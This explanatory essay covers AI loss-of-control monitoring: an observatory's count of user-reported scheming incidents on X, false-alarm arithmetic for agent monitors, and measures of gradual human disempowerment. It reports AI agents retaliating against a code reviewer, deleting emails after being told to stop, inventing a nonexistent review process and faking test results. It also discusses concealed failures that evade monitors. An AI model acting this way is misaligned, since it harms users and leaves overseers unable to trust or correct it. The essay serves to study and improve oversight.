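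For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and kept those with an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model scored the rest from 0 to 9 for how credibly they showed an AI system pursuing goals its user did not want, hiding what it was doing, or both. The researchers then merged reports of the same event.

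| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Most of these incidents were minor, and 516 scored exactly 5, which can mean that the evidence was partial or the behaviour small in scope. None scored 9. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to a widely used software library and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking the volunteer. In other cases, an agent deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and a chatbot spent months describing a review process that did not exist, including its ticket numbers.

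To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.70 between the two raters and 0.77 between their joint verdict and the best of nine models. The second figure is respectable but slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same 52 posts to choose the model.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not fully explain the increase. The increase could still reflect wider use of agents, or users who had learned to post better evidence. To distinguish between these explanations, the Observatory would need the total number of conversations, which only AI companies know. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their project to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which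 patients report bad reactions to medicines. Regulators can compare those reports with the number of prescriptions, and AI companies could publish the equivalent figure.

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. But the Observatory had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March. If it used the same method throughout, July's total was close to that earlier one, and the monthly count had fallen by about half in between. News of the Hugging Face breach also broke in July, which gave people a new reason to post about AI agents.

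The Observatory finds incidents that other records miss. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries in total in May, June and July. That database covers every kind of AI harm but relies heavily on news stories, and journalists are unlikely to write about an agent that faked software test results.

The Observatory collects only incidents that users noticed. If an AI system deceived its user successfully, the user would have nothing to post, just as an undiscovered spy adds nothing to the published figures on dwell time. X also has many users who are programmers and few who are benefit clerks, and employees often can't publish what happens at work. The Observatory therefore detects clumsy concealment by coding agents fairly well, but hardly any skilful concealment or trouble inside a ministry. It wants companies to monitor and disclose serious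 incidents, and governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily.

### Ten real cases among ten thousand false ones

AI companies can monitor agents directly instead of waiting for complaints. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the failures it is meant to detect are rare.

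Suppose people run 10 million agent sessions a day, and one in a million is truly dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. There are ten dangerous sessions, and the monitor will usually catch all of them. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Let *p* be the share of sessions that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The chance that a flagged session is dangerous is

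*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With these numbers it is about 0.001, or one in a thousand.

If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the day's alarms take about 1,670 hours, or a full working day for about 210 people. Each would check 48 alarms a day and find a real case about once a month, after dismissing roughly a thousand harmless ones. People in that position learn to expect false alarms. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into a real alert and let the test continue.

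Understaffing would delay the review of alarms. With 100 reviewers, the office would clear 4,800 alarms a day while its backlog grew by about 5,200. By the end of the first month, a new alarm would wait nearly 33 days for someone to read it. In the response formula, detection would take seconds but verification would take about a month.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help, since it would catch one more dangerous session every ten days. The false alarm rate and the share of sessions that are actually dangerous matter far more.

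| Change to the example | Real cases flagged per day | False alarms per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| False alarm rate cut to one in a million | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| A separate second check that catches 99% and wrongly passes on 1% | 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| One session in 23,500 is dangerous | 421 | 10,000 | 1 in 25 |

The last row uses the rate of break-ins that Anthropic found in its hacking tests. Those tests invited attacks, so ordinary use is presumably much safer, but nobody knows by how much.

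Adding a second check is the most practical improvement. The Observatory uses two checks, and its first model passed on about 205 posts for each one that the second found credible. The figure in the table assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use similar language models. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence where possible. For example, if the first reads an agent's written reasoning, the second could look at which files the agent opened.

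Counting alarms would not reveal that things were getting worse, either. If dangerous sessions doubled from 10 a day to 20, the daily total would rise from about 10,010 to 10,020, but chance alone would move that total by 100 or so from one day to the next. Dangerous sessions would have to increase about twentyfold before the total clearly stood out from this variation. An escalation threshold based on raw alarms would therefore trip very late, and one based on confirmed cases would depend on how fast the reviewers worked.

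Monitoring is still useful despite this example, because the right response to an alarm depends on how much disruption the response would cause. Automatically pausing every flagged session would interrupt one session in a thousand, which most users would put up with. Shutting down a data centre on the same evidence would be absurd. An operator can therefore contain a suspected failure first and verify it afterwards, as long as the containment causes little disruption and is easy to undo.

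Nobody can know whether the 99% detection rate holds for concealed failures. Engineers measure the rate by planting cases they already understand and counting how many the monitor finds, but a real concealed failure may not resemble the planted ones. Better tools, more private data and more investigators can still reduce this problem, and anyone who finds a model secretly disabling its safeguards will have little trouble persuading others that it matters.

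### What a perfect monitor would miss

A perfect monitor would raise no alarm at a ministry whose officials can no longer decide cases without AI. It would examine every session and correctly find the system following its instructions. The problem is the officials' dependence on AI, which is not a fault in any particular session.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually give up decisions. They expect loss of control to build up slowly, yet all seven of their indicators describe what an AI system does. If a ministry came to depend on an obedient system, none of the indicators would appear, and the country would stay at Level 0.

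Bollinger and colleagues come closer, arguing that a monitor also has to look at how operators respond to an agent and that no existing technical framework does this.

Governments also have a more general tool for slow dangers, the register of chronic risks. The UK's National Risk Register covers acute risks, such as floods, attacks and pandemics, and scores each for likelihood and impact. In July 2025 the government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks that build up over years, including AI. The 2023 edition of the register had already described AI as a chronic risk that might spread disinformation or, if the country handled it badly, make the economy less competitive. That edition reasonably argued for treating chronic risks separately because they mostly call for changes in policy rather than an emergency response.

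Publishing the list is worthwhile because a danger with its own entry is harder to forget, and a department can be asked what it is doing about it. In Whitehall, drug-resistant infections belong to the Department of Health and Social Care, and AI belongs mainly to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But a gradual loss of human influence would affect several departments. The first signs might appear in benefit decisions, court listings and company boardrooms. The officials running each service would see only their own part of the change, and would probably see it as an improvement in efficiency.

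The bigger weakness is that a department can watch a chronic risk grow, update the register entry and carry on as before, much as governments have done with drug resistance. This can happen because the thresholds at which the Cabinet Office takes over are for catastrophic risks.

### Measuring who still decides

A threshold must be based on a measurable quantity. Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could lose their influence without any emergency, suggest several such quantities, and others can be drawn from the work on public traces and fading oversight.

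| Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital | Nobody can say how much of a joint product is the AI's |
| Company decisions and spending that no human approves | A manager who approves everything unread counts as a human decision |
| Share of popular culture made mainly by AI | Its origin is hard to establish, and people may simply like it |
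| Complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can follow them | Laws were hard to follow long before AI |
| Public purchasing records and budgets | They show what an agency bought, not whether its officials can refuse the system's advice |
| How often people overrule the AI | The rate falls if the AI improves or if people stop checking |
| Share of cases that officials can decide unaided | It shows what officials could do, not what they are allowed to do |

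The rate at which people overrule AI is probably the easiest indicator to collect, but interpreting it requires knowing the AI's error rate. Suppose a ministry's officials overrule the AI only when it is wrong, and do so in 8% of cases in year 1 but only 2% in year 4. If the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 2.5% over that period, the officials caught 80% of its errors in both years, and they overruled it less because it had improved. If the error rate stayed at 10%, the share of errors they caught fell from 80% to 20%.

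To find out which is true, the ministry could slip 100 deliberate errors into the officials' work, count how many they correct, and fix the rest before any decision goes out. Airports already use a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage so that supervisors know whether staff are still looking. The method would also work in hospitals, banks and courts, at modest cost. But it only measures attention, and an attentive official may still have no authority to change the rules that the AI applies.

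For a whole country, the obvious measure would be how closely government policy follows what citizens want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions. Once they allowed for the wishes of the affluent and of organised interests, average citizens seemed to have almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine questions in ten, which leaves little evidence on who prevails when they differ. If researchers can't settle how much influence ordinary Americans had before chatbots existed, they will struggle to show that AI has reduced it.

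A single agreed measure of human influence seems unlikely soon, but narrower measures for particular institutions are much more promising. For the ministry, a count of the officials who could still decide an appeal would have been enough.

Someone must also be required to act on the figures, as English hospital trusts were with MRSA. For slow national problems, the Climate Change Act 2008 is a useful model. It sets legal limits on emissions and requires an independent committee to report to Parliament each year on progress, and ministers to reply. A similar law could make large public bodies publish the share of planted errors that their staff catch and the share of cases that staff could decide without AI. If either fell below a set level, the minister would have to tell Parliament within, say, 60 days how it would recover, or argue openly that the lost skill no longer mattered.

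Some ministers would make that argument, and sometimes they would be right, since few people regret that clerks no longer add up columns by hand. The duty would at least turn a gradual, unplanned change into a decision that somebody had made and could reverse. It would not guarantee a good decision, because a minister could reply every year and change nothing. Managers might also warn staff before the planted errors arrived, so an outside auditor would have to choose the day.
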